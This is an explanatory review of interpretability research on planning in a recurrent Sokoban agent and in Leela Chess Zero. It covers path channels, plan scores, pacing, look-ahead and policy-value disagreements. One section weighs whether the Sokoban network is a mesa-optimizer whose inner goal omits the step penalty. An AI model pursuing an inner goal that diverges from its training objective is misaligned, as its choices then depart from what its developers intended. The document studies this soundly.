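Kernels in the recurrent layers then lengthen these pieces. In a box-right channel, a forward kernel copies activation one square to the right, where the push would leave the box, and a backward kernel copies it one square to the left, where the box would have come from. Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels. They encode how a push moves a box, a rule of the game that nobody gave the network. Other kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. These turning kernels have smaller weights than the forward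 and backward ones, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

On their own, the same kernels would extend a route through walls and past targets. The encoder and the entity channels prevent this by adding negative values at walls, at targets and beside boxes, which cancel the unwanted extension.

An intervention on large boards supports this account. A route's activation fades as the route gets longer, because training on small boards made the recurrent kernels only as strong as those boards required. The unmodified network fails on zigzag levels more than 15 squares wide. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the kernels' weights by 1.2, it solved such levels up to 25 squares wide. Much larger factors made the network unreliable, and routes got stuck in loops.

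### Competition between routes

Often more than one route survives, and the short-term box-movement channels then compete through a winner-takes-all mechanism. On each square, a channel reinforces itself and suppresses the channels for other directions. The strength of activation determines which route stays, so it acts as a plan score. This does not establish whether the score reflects reward.

A simplified calculation shows how a small lead becomes decisive. Late in training, the average weight from a direction to itself was about 0.5, and the average weight between different directions was about −0.2. Suppose that on the box's square the down channel has an activation of 0.60 and the right channel 0.50. If we ignore the gates and all other input, the next values are

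down: 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.20

right: 0.5 × 0.50 − 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.13

The lead has grown from 20 per cent to about 54 per cent. After another round the values are 0.074 and 0.025, and after a third the right channel falls below zero. In the real network, other inputs sustain the stronger channel's activation, and the gates help to suppress the weaker one.

Taufeeque and colleagues observed this in a level where a box can reach its target by two equally short routes, down then right or right then down. Both routes appear at the first tick, with similar activation on the box's square. By the end of the second step, the network has selected the down-first route there, because the down channels reinforce themselves more strongly than the right channels do. This selection depends on the weights between the channels, since both routes stay active without them.

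Long-term channels do not take part in this competition, so the network can hold a later push in a different direction without suppressing it. After 19 million of the two billion training steps, channels already reinforced their own direction and inhibited the others. Further training mainly enlarged the weights that produce these effects.

### One route from dead end to solution

All these parts work together in a 20-by-20 level that Taufeeque and colleagues built to make the network backtrack. The level has one box and one target, with a dead end between them that looks like a promising route.

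1. **Start.** The encoder activates path channels beside the box and the target. One piece of route grows forward from the box and another grows backward from the target.
2. **Junction.** The piece from the target reaches a square, D1, where it could continue up the board or turn left. Continuing up means that the box would arrive from above, so it activates a box-down channel. Turning left activates a box-right channel. The straight kernels have larger weights, so the box-down activation is stronger and suppresses the alternative.
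3. **Dead end.** The route continues up to a wall at D2, turns into a box-right channel and runs into another wall at D3. There the o gate becomes strongly negative, and so does the channel's activation.
4. **Backtracking.** The extension kernels copy negative values just as they copy positive ones. A box following this route would pass D3 before D2 and D1, so the forward kernels carry the negative activation from D3 back toward D1 and erase the route on the way.
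5. **Second attempt.** The box-down activation at D1 weakens and no longer suppresses the box-right channel. The route now grows to the left, meets the piece that has been growing from the box, and completes a valid solution.

To test whether the negative activation causes the backtracking, the researchers made the activation at the walls around D3 positive. The route then stayed in the dead end, and the network tried to join the two pieces straight through the wall.

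Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the test on cases from 512 levels in which the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in a single step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. They made the negative value positive and checked whether the planned square kept its activation. It did in 85.1 per cent of cases for long-term channels and 48.9 per cent for short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels also come from competition between routes and from rules that avoid ruining the level, which they suggest explains the lower figure.

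The long-term result is good evidence that negative activation can erase a neighbouring part of a plan. But the researchers chose cases that already looked like backtracking, so the percentages do not measure how much of the network's pruning works this way. They also measured only one adjacent square, and they traced the process through to a new route only in the detailed example.

### Replication and gaps

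Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting points. Automatic labelling found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 found by hand in the original network. All four had plan extension kernels, and most showed the full winner-takes-all pattern, in which each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. The structure therefore recurs across training runs. The researchers did not repeat the backtracking test on the new networks, so the evidence for that mechanism comes only from the original network.

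The account may not extend to other designs. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a ResNet, a convolutional network without recurrent memory, but neither group traced its mechanism in the same detail. Even for DRC(3,3), Taufeeque and colleagues cannot explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, which it sometimes does to reduce walking. They also found that slightly changing an obstacle or moving the agent one square can change which route the network chooses, in ways that do not correspond to the best plan.

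## What the Sokoban network's plan scores measure

The Sokoban network chooses between competing routes using a plan score, which could be a value estimate, a heuristic or a representation of the reward. A value estimate should fall as a route gets longer, because extra steps lower the return. A representation of the reward should be positive where the environment gives positive rewards and negative where it gives penalties. A heuristic need not follow either pattern, as long as the routes with high scores usually turn out well.

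### The case for a value function

In *Path Channels*, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the activations work much like a value function. They divide search into four parts: a representation of states, a transition model that gives the states reachable from each one, a heuristic that determines which states to examine next, and a value function that determines which plan to choose at the end. Under this scheme, A*'s value function is the length of the completed path, and AlphaZero's is the backed-up estimate. The Sokoban network chooses its plan through a winner-takes-all competition between directions, which the strongest activation wins.

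The scores also spread somewhat like values in a tree search. Positive activation from targets and negative activation from obstacles travel along a route, so a dead end weakens the activation of the squares leading to it, much as a bad final position lowers the score of the moves before it. When a route growing from a box could join more than one segment growing from a target, the competition connects it to the stronger segment.

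Some failed edits are also consistent with this account. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's activations to make it push a box in a different direction, which worked in 49.3 per cent of cases. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Some increase is expected from making three attempts instead of one, but they also noticed that the edits seemed to work only when the new push would not leave a box stuck. A good value estimate would be very low for a push that strands a box, but a simple rule against such pushes would have the same effect.

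The four-part scheme defines a value function as anything that decides between plans, which could include a count of squares or a preference for straight lines. The competition between routes shows that the network evaluates plans by activation strength, at least when choosing a box's route. Whether activation strength also estimates the return depends on what makes one activation stronger than another.

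### Where the scores differ from reward and return

The signs of the activations do not match the rewards. Walls produce strong negative activation, but trying to push a box into a wall carries only the 0.1 penalty that applies to every step. The negative values mark pushes that cannot happen. Positive activation starts at boxes as well as targets, although a box away from a target brings no reward. No reward corresponds to the negative values that stop routes at targets, or to the routes that the network produces on boards with no agent.

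The scores also lack a step cost. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that the value in the path channels does not capture a plan's length. If so, it cannot reflect discounting either.

Activation fades along very long routes, a little like a discounted reward, but faster. On a 40 by 40 board, the network's routes fade out after 10 to 15 squares, whereas a discount of 0.97 per step leaves 63 per cent of a reward after fifteen steps. The fading also depends on the route's shape, because the kernels are biased towards straight lines.

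The true return partly justifies this preference for straight lines. Whenever a box's route turns, the agent needs at least two extra steps to walk round to another side of the box, so it takes fewer steps to push a box along a straight route than along a winding one of the same length. The true return does not justify the network's bias toward starting down rather than right, because an accurate estimate of return would give two equally short routes the same score.

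### The two-route experiment

To test whether the network values short routes, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by a left route of 13 squares or a right route of 7. Normally the network would build both routes from scratch and finish the shorter one sooner. To remove this advantage, the researchers wrote nearly complete versions of both routes into the network's starting memory and let it finish them.

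At first each route lacked two squares. Both reached the target, but the longer one arrived with higher activation, and the network kept it and erased the shorter one. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the higher activation to the straight-line kernels. When they changed the starting memory so that the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter route.

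The longer route takes six more pushes, which reduces the total reward by 0.6, at 0.1 per push. Discounting makes the loss larger. If this is the last box and the agent can push it without interruption, the return is 8.52 for the short route and 6.54 for the long one. About 1.5 of the 1.98 difference comes from receiving the final reward six steps later. Walking around the box at turns would change these figures by an amount that depends on each route's shape.

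Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network prefers a valid plan that is closer to completion over a shorter plan. The table compares that interpretation with a ranking by return and adds a third starting state that they did not test.

| Missing from the 13-square route | Missing from the 7-square route | Higher return | First to connect | Network's choice |
|---:|---:|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 squares | Tie | 13 squares |
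| 3 | 2 | 7 squares | 7 squares | 7 squares |
| 2 | 3 | 7 squares | 13 squares | Not tested |

The route lengths do not change between the first two rows. Removing one planted square from the long route reversed the network's choice, so the state of the unfinished plan matters. But which route connects first cannot explain the first row, where both routes had the same distance left to grow and the strength of the activation decided the choice.

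Removing a square also removes some activation, so the second result does not show whether the route won because its activation arrived first or because it was stronger. If the long route won in the untested state, that would show that a head start can outweigh six extra pushes. Repeating the test with the straight finish on the short route would show how much of the first result came from the shape of the routes. With one level and two starting states, the experiment is good evidence against a reliable preference for short routes, but it does not measure how much timing and strength each contribute.

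### Whether the race is a step cost in disguise

A planner can account for a penalty on each step without representing that penalty as a number. Breadth-first search explores a maze outward from the start, one step at a time in every direction, and stops at the first path that reaches the goal. This path is a shortest one, even though the search never adds up or compares lengths.

The Sokoban network may do something similar. A route that grows by one square from each end per convolution needs about four convolutions to cover 7 squares and about seven to cover 13, so in ordinary play the shorter route usually connects first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues say this is why the network usually seems to prefer short routes. Training rewarded fast solutions, so it plausibly favoured weights that produce this competition. On this view, the scores leave out the step penalty because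 shorter routes already tend to win by connecting first.

Planting the routes separates the time a route takes to form from its length. When the long route was already nearly finished, the network chose it despite its six extra pushes, and the score did not correct for the length. The score may still be a value estimate. The network never starts a training level with two nearly finished routes in its memory, so training could not correct this choice, and value estimates can be badly wrong on inputs unlike those they were learned from.

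The defender is right that the experiment does not show how often the network chooses badly in ordinary play. Because of the race, a score without a length term can usually select routes with a high return, which makes it a good heuristic. To be an estimate of return, the score would also have to change with the return when the route's head start stays the same, and no experiment has shown that it does.

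Ordinary levels might still produce milder versions of the conflict. The network keeps its routes from one move to the next, and pushing one box away can open a shortcut for another box whose longer route is already complete. If a complete route suppresses competing routes, the network should sometimes keep the longer one. This may be why it missed two of the shortcuts that Bush and colleagues opened during play.

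Taufeeque and colleagues found mixed evidence in 2024 on whether the network prefers shorter routes. In one custom level with two equally good paths, the agent took three steps along one, returned to the start and took the other, wasting six steps even though its memory had not been edited. On a nearly empty board, the researchers used edits to steer a box along a roundabout route for four steps, and the network switched to a shorter route when they stopped. The edits had changed only single squares of the plan, so a better route may have remained in the other activations throughout. Counting how often the network keeps a longer route after a shortcut opens in standard levels would tell us more than further examples like these.

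### The value head as a count of squares

The critic must account for route length because the return depends on it. To find out how it does this, Taufeeque and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the network's activations.

| What the probe received | Variance in the critic's output explained |
|---|---:|
| All squares of one layer | 97.7–99.7% |
| The average of each channel over the board | 95.2–99.5% |
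| A single square | 41.0–79.2% |

Averaging a channel over the board keeps its total activation but discards where it is active. This barely reduced the accuracy, so the critic's output must depend mostly on these totals. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the probes indirectly count the squares the agent will step on, a number that almost fully determines the return. In *Path Channels*, they think the value head itself likely counts the active squares in the path channels.

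They did not test this by intervention. A count of active squares fits the probe results, but so would other totals that vary with the return, such as the number of boxes still off their targets. A direct test would add active squares to the path channels and check whether the critic's output falls by about as much as the extra steps would reduce the return. The two-route level could also test this. If the value head counts squares, its output should be lower after the network chooses the 13-square route than after it chooses the 7-square route, by roughly 2 in the simple case calculated above.

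If the suggestion is correct, the network accounts for step costs only after it has formed a plan. The critic's output would then estimate how well the selected plan will do but play no part in selecting it. This would also explain why the researchers could predict the critic's output so well yet found no sign of separate values for competing plans when they inspected the single-square probes.

### Pacing

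The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. Taufeeque and colleagues found 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them starting within the first five steps. They argue that the agent uses these cycles to gain time for planning, even though each step lowers its total reward by 0.1 and delays the solution.

The network's plans were less developed when the agent began to pace. At the start of a pacing cycle, the decoded plan had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false predictions) of 51 per cent, against 68 per cent at comparable moments without pacing. During cycles, the score rose by 0.96 percentage points per step, against 0.60 otherwise, and the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, against 1.37. Weak plans have more room to improve, so these differences alone do not show what the pacing is for.

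Interventions provide better evidence. When Taufeeque and colleagues gave the network six extra thinking steps at the start, about 75 per cent of the early cycles disappeared. They also held the agent still just before it would have begun a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. This removed 82 per cent of the cycles, according to their summary of the work. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent then spent 30 steps or more on the same path it had taken without the pause. Pacing and standing still are therefore largely interchangeable, which makes sense if the network needs the computing time rather than the movement.

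Taufeeque and colleagues also trained new networks that could choose to stand still. Moving carried a penalty of 0.1 as before, while standing still carried a penalty of 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often the agent did so instead of walking in circles, while the total time on both stayed roughly constant. Some circling remained even when standing still had the smaller penalty, so a small share of the cycles may be accidental.

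A rough calculation shows why training could favour pacing. Suppose the agent can solve a level in seven more steps, for a return of 8.52, but a hasty push might ruin the level and leave a return of about −3.33. Stepping away and back lowers the return of the solution to 7.82. If the two extra steps remove the danger completely, they raise the expected return whenever the risk of a ruinous push is above about 6 per cent.

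This trade-off involves the return, but the network need not calculate the return to make it. In the experiment with different penalties, each penalty had its own network, so training could adjust the weights until pacing increased the return. None of these networks received the penalty as an input or had to respond to a new one during play. A probe for whether the agent was in a cycle also performed poorly, with an F1 score of 31 per cent, against 13 per cent for always answering yes. The network may have learned to circle when its plan is weak. Pacing shows that training took account of step penalties, but not whether the plan scores do.

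The agent solves some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it pushes the first box onto a target about four steps too early in these levels. The immediate +1 for placing the box could be the reason. The race between routes could also explain it, since a nearby box's route connects early and the agent can act on it before the rest of the plan is ready. Taufeeque and colleagues add in their 2024 post that acting early may be beneficial, because solving fewer levels more quickly can bring a higher return. Retraining the network without the +1 would help to distinguish these explanations.

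### Behaviour that none of the readings explains

The network is sensitive to small changes in an obstacle or in the agent's position, which neither an accurate value estimate nor a simple race between routes would predict. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues describe, the agent keeps trying indefinitely to put two boxes onto the same target. In another, extra thinking time leads it to a slower solution with unnecessary backtracking, so more computation does not always bring the plan closer to the highest return.

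The two-route result comes from a single network, whose convolutions link a route's length to the time needed to complete it. A transformer can pass information between distant squares in one step, so it would not automatically have this link and might need to represent length in another way. In a game that penalizes some moves more than others, the link would not be enough to find the best route, because the shortest route would not always have the lowest total penalty. Every move in Sokoban has the same penalty, so a score that omits it can still work well.

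### The claim to have found a mesa-optimizer

The title of the first preprint of *Path Channels*, in 2025, mentioned a value function. For the version at the ICLR 2026 conference, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the title to name the path channels and the plan extension kernels. The abstract describes part of a learned transition model and does not mention a value function. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues' slides for the conference, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, list plans, a transition model and "sort of a value function" among the findings. This weaker wording fits the evidence better, since the scores select plans but do not track the return closely.

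The researchers also still claim that the network is a mesa-optimizer, a term Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a trained system that itself optimises for a goal. Training is the outer optimiser and the trained system is the inner one, whose goal may differ from the training objective. Taufeeque and colleagues presented the Sokoban network as a clear example in 2024, before anyone had traced its planning mechanism. A commenter on their post asked whether the network used the extra thinking time for search, which the definition requires, or only for more elaborate processing of the board. One reply called the network a very good "candidate" but left open how good a candidate it was.

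Whether the network searches depends partly on the definition of search. The 2024 paper tentatively concluded that it does not, using a strict definition that requires generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. Under the slides' broader definition, an algorithm only has to consider many plans and pick the best by some evaluation criterion. The competition between routes meets the broader definition. It meets the strict one only if connecting a box to a target counts as a predicted outcome and the strength of the connection counts as its value.

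Even a simple maze-solving network can count as a learned optimizer. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes earlier work, from February 2023, at FAR.AI, the research organisation behind the Sokoban studies. The network solves mazes without loops by marking dead ends and working back from them until only the path between two points remains. The post calls it "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but adds that its range of goals is too limited to make it useful for studying more capable optimizers. The Sokoban network solves a much harder problem, in which moves can be irreversible and boxes can block each other, but the only goal that researchers have found in its planning is to connect boxes to targets.

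If the network is a mesa-optimizer in this sense, its inner goal differs from the training objective because it leaves out the penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues call this difference benign, which is reasonable for levels like those in training, since short routes usually connect first and the agent solves almost all ordinary test levels. But the planted routes show that the same goal can lead the agent to make a worse choice when a longer route has a head start.

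## What Leela Chess Zero represents about future moves

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, and its network is normally used within the same kind of tree search. Researchers test whether the network also looks ahead by itself by switching off this search and studying a single pass from one board position to the move probabilities. Leela still plays well without search. A slightly smaller version reached ratings above 2600 this way on the chess site Lichess, below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

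### The network and its training targets

Most of the research concerns the version of Leela that Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). It has 15 layers and, by their count, 109 million parameters. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek count about 95 million in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025).

The network is a transformer whose input positions are the 64 squares of the board. Each layer first passes information between squares, then processes each square separately. Each layer has 24 attention heads that pass the information, and each head computes a 64-by-64 table of weights that set how much information every square receives from every other.

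The policy head and the value head both read from this shared body of 15 layers. The value head combines all 64 squares into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. The policy head gives each legal move a a number z_a, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with a softmax:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

A move's logit depends only on the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves (the source) and the one it lands on (the target). Researchers can therefore guess where the network might store a future move.

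The two heads learn from different targets. For every position in a training game, the policy head learns to match the share of visits that a tree search gave to each move, by minimising

−Σ_a [N(s,a) / Σ_b N(s,b)] log π(a|s)

where N(s,a) is the number of visits to move a. The value head learns to predict the result of the game. Suppose a search spends 480 of its 600 visits on move A, 90 on B and 30 on C. The policy head's target is then 80, 15 and 5 per cent, whether the player goes on to win or lose. The result changes only the value head's target.

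In chess the reward is the result of the game, and it enters the policy head's target only through the search. The search uses a value head trained on earlier results and, as in AlphaZero, the true results of any finished games in its tree. In the Sokoban agent, the reward directly helps determine whether training makes a chosen move more or less likely. Results also affect Leela's policy head indirectly, because training the value head on them adjusts the shared body, which changes the activations that the policy head takes as input.

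The network that Jenner and colleagues studied is one step further from the reward, because Leela's developers trained it on searches by an earlier model. Its own value head never guided the searches it imitates. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained a newer Leela network in a similar way on stored games. In their early experiments, playing strength was almost the same whether the stored games came from searches with a convolutional network or with a transformer. They infer that the strength of the search matters far more than the type of network it uses.

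Reward can also train the policy more directly. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, argue that visit counts are a noisy guide to the move most likely to win when no search follows. They trained a newer Leela network further through self-play without search, using the value head as a critic, much as in the Sokoban agent's training. About 2,000 updates raised puzzle accuracy from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, while playing strength stayed level or rose slightly. The studies of look-ahead, by contrast, examined networks that only imitate search.

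### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which look-ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move, and used a tiny Leela network of 390,000 parameters to remove the easy ones. They kept a puzzle only if the tiny network gave each of the player's correct moves at most 10 per cent probability and the large network gave each at least 50 per cent. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

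"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" counts each player's turn as one move, so the player makes the first and third moves and the opponent makes the second. In its main example, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, it should already represent information about the rook move while choosing the knight move, perhaps in its activations for the h4 square.

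They tested this with activation patching:

1. They made a corrupted copy of the position by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. The change had to make the large network abandon the winning move while barely affecting the tiny network.
2. They ran the large network on the corrupted position and saved its activations.
3. They ran it on the original position, but replaced the activations at one square in one layer with the saved ones.
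4. They measured how far the log odds of the correct move, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell.

In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13. The comparison was with the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the targets of the first and third moves. The largest effect among them in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50 per cent to 37.

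A square can be important without representing a future move. In the example, h4 might matter simply because a rook can reach it. Jenner and colleagues therefore traced where the information goes. One attention head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, where the policy head can use it. Zeroing that connection, one of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

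Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network represents the consequences of the third move. Some of the network's attention heads follow the way knights, bishops or rooks move. The researchers blocked the information leaving the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would land there, such as the rook heads at h4. In puzzles with more than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Since the piece has not yet reached that square, this is the most direct evidence that the network computes what a future move would do.

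Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move's target square from the network's activations, given the first move's target square. Its accuracy peaked at 92 per cent after layer 12, against 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. The accuracy could be this high because the network had solved all the puzzles and the opponent's replies were mostly forced. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the probe test on the version of the network that also receives the preceding positions, and reached 90 per cent on solved puzzles. They found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where the network finds a solution but then chooses another move.

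The effects depend on the kind of puzzle. In 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. When the two squares differ, nearly all the effects are weaker, and removing L12H12's main connection has less effect than removing all its others. The results therefore establish look-ahead only in a particular class of tactical positions, and the network may choose most of its moves without it. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line per puzzle, and they say they did not test whether the network compares lines, which is what distinguishes search from look-ahead.

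### Longer lines and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer puzzles and found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, the player's fourth. The evidence is weaker for later moves. Patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for it did only slightly better than one on a random network.

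The fifth move's square matters most when the opponent's fourth move captures the piece that has just moved, and hardly at all when the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. The effects of the third move's square follow the same order. The head L12H12 also carries information back from the fifth move in some of these puzzles, so the network seems to reuse one mechanism at several distances. L12H12 matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, matters more in lines that do not. Cruz acknowledges that the results cannot settle whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

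To look for more than one line, Cruz searched 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles for positions with two promising continuations, A and B. The conditions were strict:

- The network gave each of the two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent.
- After either first move, it gave one reply at least 70 per cent, and then one third move at least 70 per cent.
- One of the two lines was the puzzle's solution, which was three moves long and did not end in checkmate.
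- The first and third moves of the two lines landed on four different squares.

Only 609 puzzles qualified. Cruz patched activations one square at a time, using corrupted boards that made both first moves much less likely. Patching the target square of line B's first move consistently raised the odds of line A's first move, and patching the target square of B's third move often did too. Both results also held when the lines were swapped.

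The published plots cover four groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles, fewer than half of the 609. Two of the groups are smaller than the minimum of 50 that Cruz set for the single-line analysis. In half to two thirds of the puzzles, the network gave the two first moves noticeably different probabilities, which may have reduced the effects. Leaving out checkmates removed a possible source of confusion, but it also removed the positions in which L12H12 is most active.

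### Does Leela compare the lines?

The effect of patching the first move's target is little evidence of whether the network compares the two lines, because the policy head computes B's logit partly from that square. The effect at the third move's target is more informative, since it suggests that the network represents a later step of line B and that this step affects the choice between the two first moves.

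But A can gain even if nothing inside the network compares it with B. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so lowering B's logit raises A's probability. Suppose A and B each have a 45 per cent probability and all other moves share 10 per cent. If patching lowers B's logit by 1 and changes no other logit, A rises to 63 per cent and its log odds increase by 0.73.

The logits would show whether the lines interact before the softmax. If damage to line B raised A's logit relative to those of unrelated moves, the two lines would be competing inside the network, as routes do in the Sokoban network. Cruz's measurements use log odds, which mix this kind of competition with the effect of the softmax. The results for L12H12 suggest little competition, at least in that head. The head carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but hardly any between lines. Connections between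 lines appeared in a few positions that Cruz composed by hand, in which two first moves led to checkmate. No Lichess puzzle had this feature, and the network did not always find the mates.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), by Lin, Jin and colleagues, addresses the question in a newer and larger Leela network. They broke the network's computation into features that each respond to a pattern, such as an opposing knight or a square that a rook defends. For each of the two most probable moves in a position, they found the 100 features that most affected the move's probability. They then measured the overlap between the two sets by dividing the number of shared features by the number in either set.

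| Positions | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 100 (approx.) |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First choice leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| First choice leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Randomly chosen features | 0.17% | Fewer than 1 |

Lin and colleagues also removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. In positions where the first choice leads clearly, the average effect was 67.1 per cent on features for the same move and 1.8 per cent on features for the other move. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel.

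The contrast is largest in positions where the first choice leads the second by at least 80 percentage points. The second move then has a probability of at most 10 per cent, so the network may barely have developed a line for it. Positions where the two moves have similar probabilities are more relevant, and there the overlap is about five times as large, though still small. The design of the policy head also encourages separation, because two moves with different sources and targets take their logits from different squares. An average over many pairs of features could also hide a few strong connections through which one line suppresses another.

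Separate features can also depend on the same facts about the board. In one position, Lin and colleagues removed a feature that marks White's pawn on g2. The logit of an immediate checkmate rose by 1.49, while the logits of the two rival moves fell by 3.05 and 4.19. Logits are computed before the softmax, so the softmax cannot explain why they changed in opposite directions. Information about the pawn could have reached each move separately, so the result doesn't show that one line suppressed another.

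Comparing chess lines by value would also require considering the opponent's best replies. Patching the squares of those replies has little direct effect on Leela's choice, though Cruz's probes could predict them with high accuracy. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look worse. In one difficult position, Lin and colleagues found features for a plausible reply among those that supported a knight sacrifice. They also traced information about a rook checkmate on h4 back to a knight sacrifice on g6, which confirms that the newer network looks ahead.

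These findings make it likely that Leela sometimes represents two lines and that each contributes to the logit of its own first move. The softmax then ranks those moves. This is search in a weak sense, with the logit as the evaluation criterion, but the network does not have to estimate how good each line's outcome is. For example, a familiar sacrifice could raise a move's logit because the searches Leela was trained on usually gave such moves many visits. Even a policy head that matched these visit counts perfectly would sometimes put a move with a lower estimated value first, because the counts also depend on the earlier policy's preferences.

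An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by keeping the moves of line B fixed while changing what the line wins, for example a pawn, a knight or a rook. If the logit of B's first move rose steadily with the gain across many patterns, the network would probably be evaluating outcomes. If the logit depended mainly on whether the pattern was present, a learned heuristic would be the better explanation. Cruz's experiment either damages a line or leaves it intact, so it cannot distinguish them.

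Lin and colleagues found features that track value. In the last layer, one feature is active across the whole board when the value head's estimate is above 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and another when it is below −0.8. About 90 per cent of the first feature's activations and 83 per cent of the second's fit these descriptions. Both features describe the position as a whole, and the value head would need this information even if the policy head ignored it. None of the features that Lin and colleagues list gives each candidate line a separate value.

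## When Leela's chosen move and its value estimate disagree

Researchers can compare the move Leela's policy ranks first with the value head's estimates for the positions that different moves lead to. Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of positions where the two disagree. They were investigating whether Leela sometimes favours a winning move partway through its computation and then drops it.

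### Reading the policy layer by layer

Each of Leela's layers consists of an attention step between squares and a feed-forward step within each square. Each step adds its output f(h) to the current activations h and normalises the result:

h ← Norm(αh + f(h))

Here α is a constant of about 2.34. To read the policy after a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set f(h) to zero in every later step, kept the normalisation, and passed the activations of all 64 squares through the policy head. This adapts the logit lens, a method first used on language models. The adapted method gives each layer its own probabilities for the legal moves.

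In a tournament without search, the policy read after layer 5 had an Elo rating of 993. The rating was 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 13 is the second to last, and the last layer adds about 600 points.

### Forgotten puzzles

In a forgotten puzzle, the correct first move has the highest probability at some earlier layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues searched about 900,000 Lichess puzzles for these, using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues to remove easy puzzles and unpredictable replies. They also required Leela to give each of the player's later moves more than 50 per cent probability once the earlier moves had been played. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that Leela solves.

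The table shows six forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues describe in detail. The last two columns give the value head's win probability for the player after each move.

| Correct move | Probability after layer 13 | Final probability | Leela's choice | Final probability | Win after correct move | Win after Leela's choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Queen takes f1 | 30.6% | 5.8% | Queen to c8 | 37.0% | 99.8% | 0.3% |
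| Rook takes g7 | 50.8% | 31.6% | King to f1 | 53.0% | 99.5% | 0.9% |
| Pawn to g5 | 41.9% | 11.2% | Queen to d3 | 29.1% | 98.3% | 0.8% |
| Queen takes c8 | 54.1% | 28.7% | Queen takes a7 | 63.7% | 100.0% | 0.3% |
| Rook takes g4 | 61.0% | 12.1% | Rook to f1 | 40.4% | 97.9% | 0.8% |
| Queen takes b1 | 57.0% | 36.0% | Pawn to b5 | 36.1% | 99.3% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the policy gives almost equal probabilities to two moves, though the value head estimates that one almost certainly wins and the other almost certainly loses. All six correct moves still rank first after layer 13, which happens in only 43.7 per cent of forgotten puzzles.

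The solutions to the forgotten puzzles tend to be aggressive. In 87.3 per cent of them, the player temporarily gives up material, and nearly half end in checkmate. More than three quarters of the correct moves are captures or checks, whereas Leela chooses a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases.

### The value head's estimates after each move

To compare the policy and value heads, Sandmann and colleagues played the correct move, ran the network on the resulting position and recorded the value head's estimate of the player's win probability. They did the same for the move the policy had chosen. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the win probability was higher after the correct move.

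A one-move search using the value head would try every legal move in this way and choose the one with the highest estimate. In those 97.0 per cent of puzzles, it would have chosen a different move from Leela's, because at least one alternative scored higher. The policy therefore does not reproduce this search.

Sandmann and colleagues selected positions in which the policy is wrong and one other move is clearly best. Any reasonably accurate value head would usually favour the correct move in these positions, so the percentage does not measure how often the heads disagree in ordinary chess.

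The comparison also favors the value head, which evaluates the board after the move, while the policy head chooses from a single pass on the original position. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the value head on the original position, it did not detect the win either.

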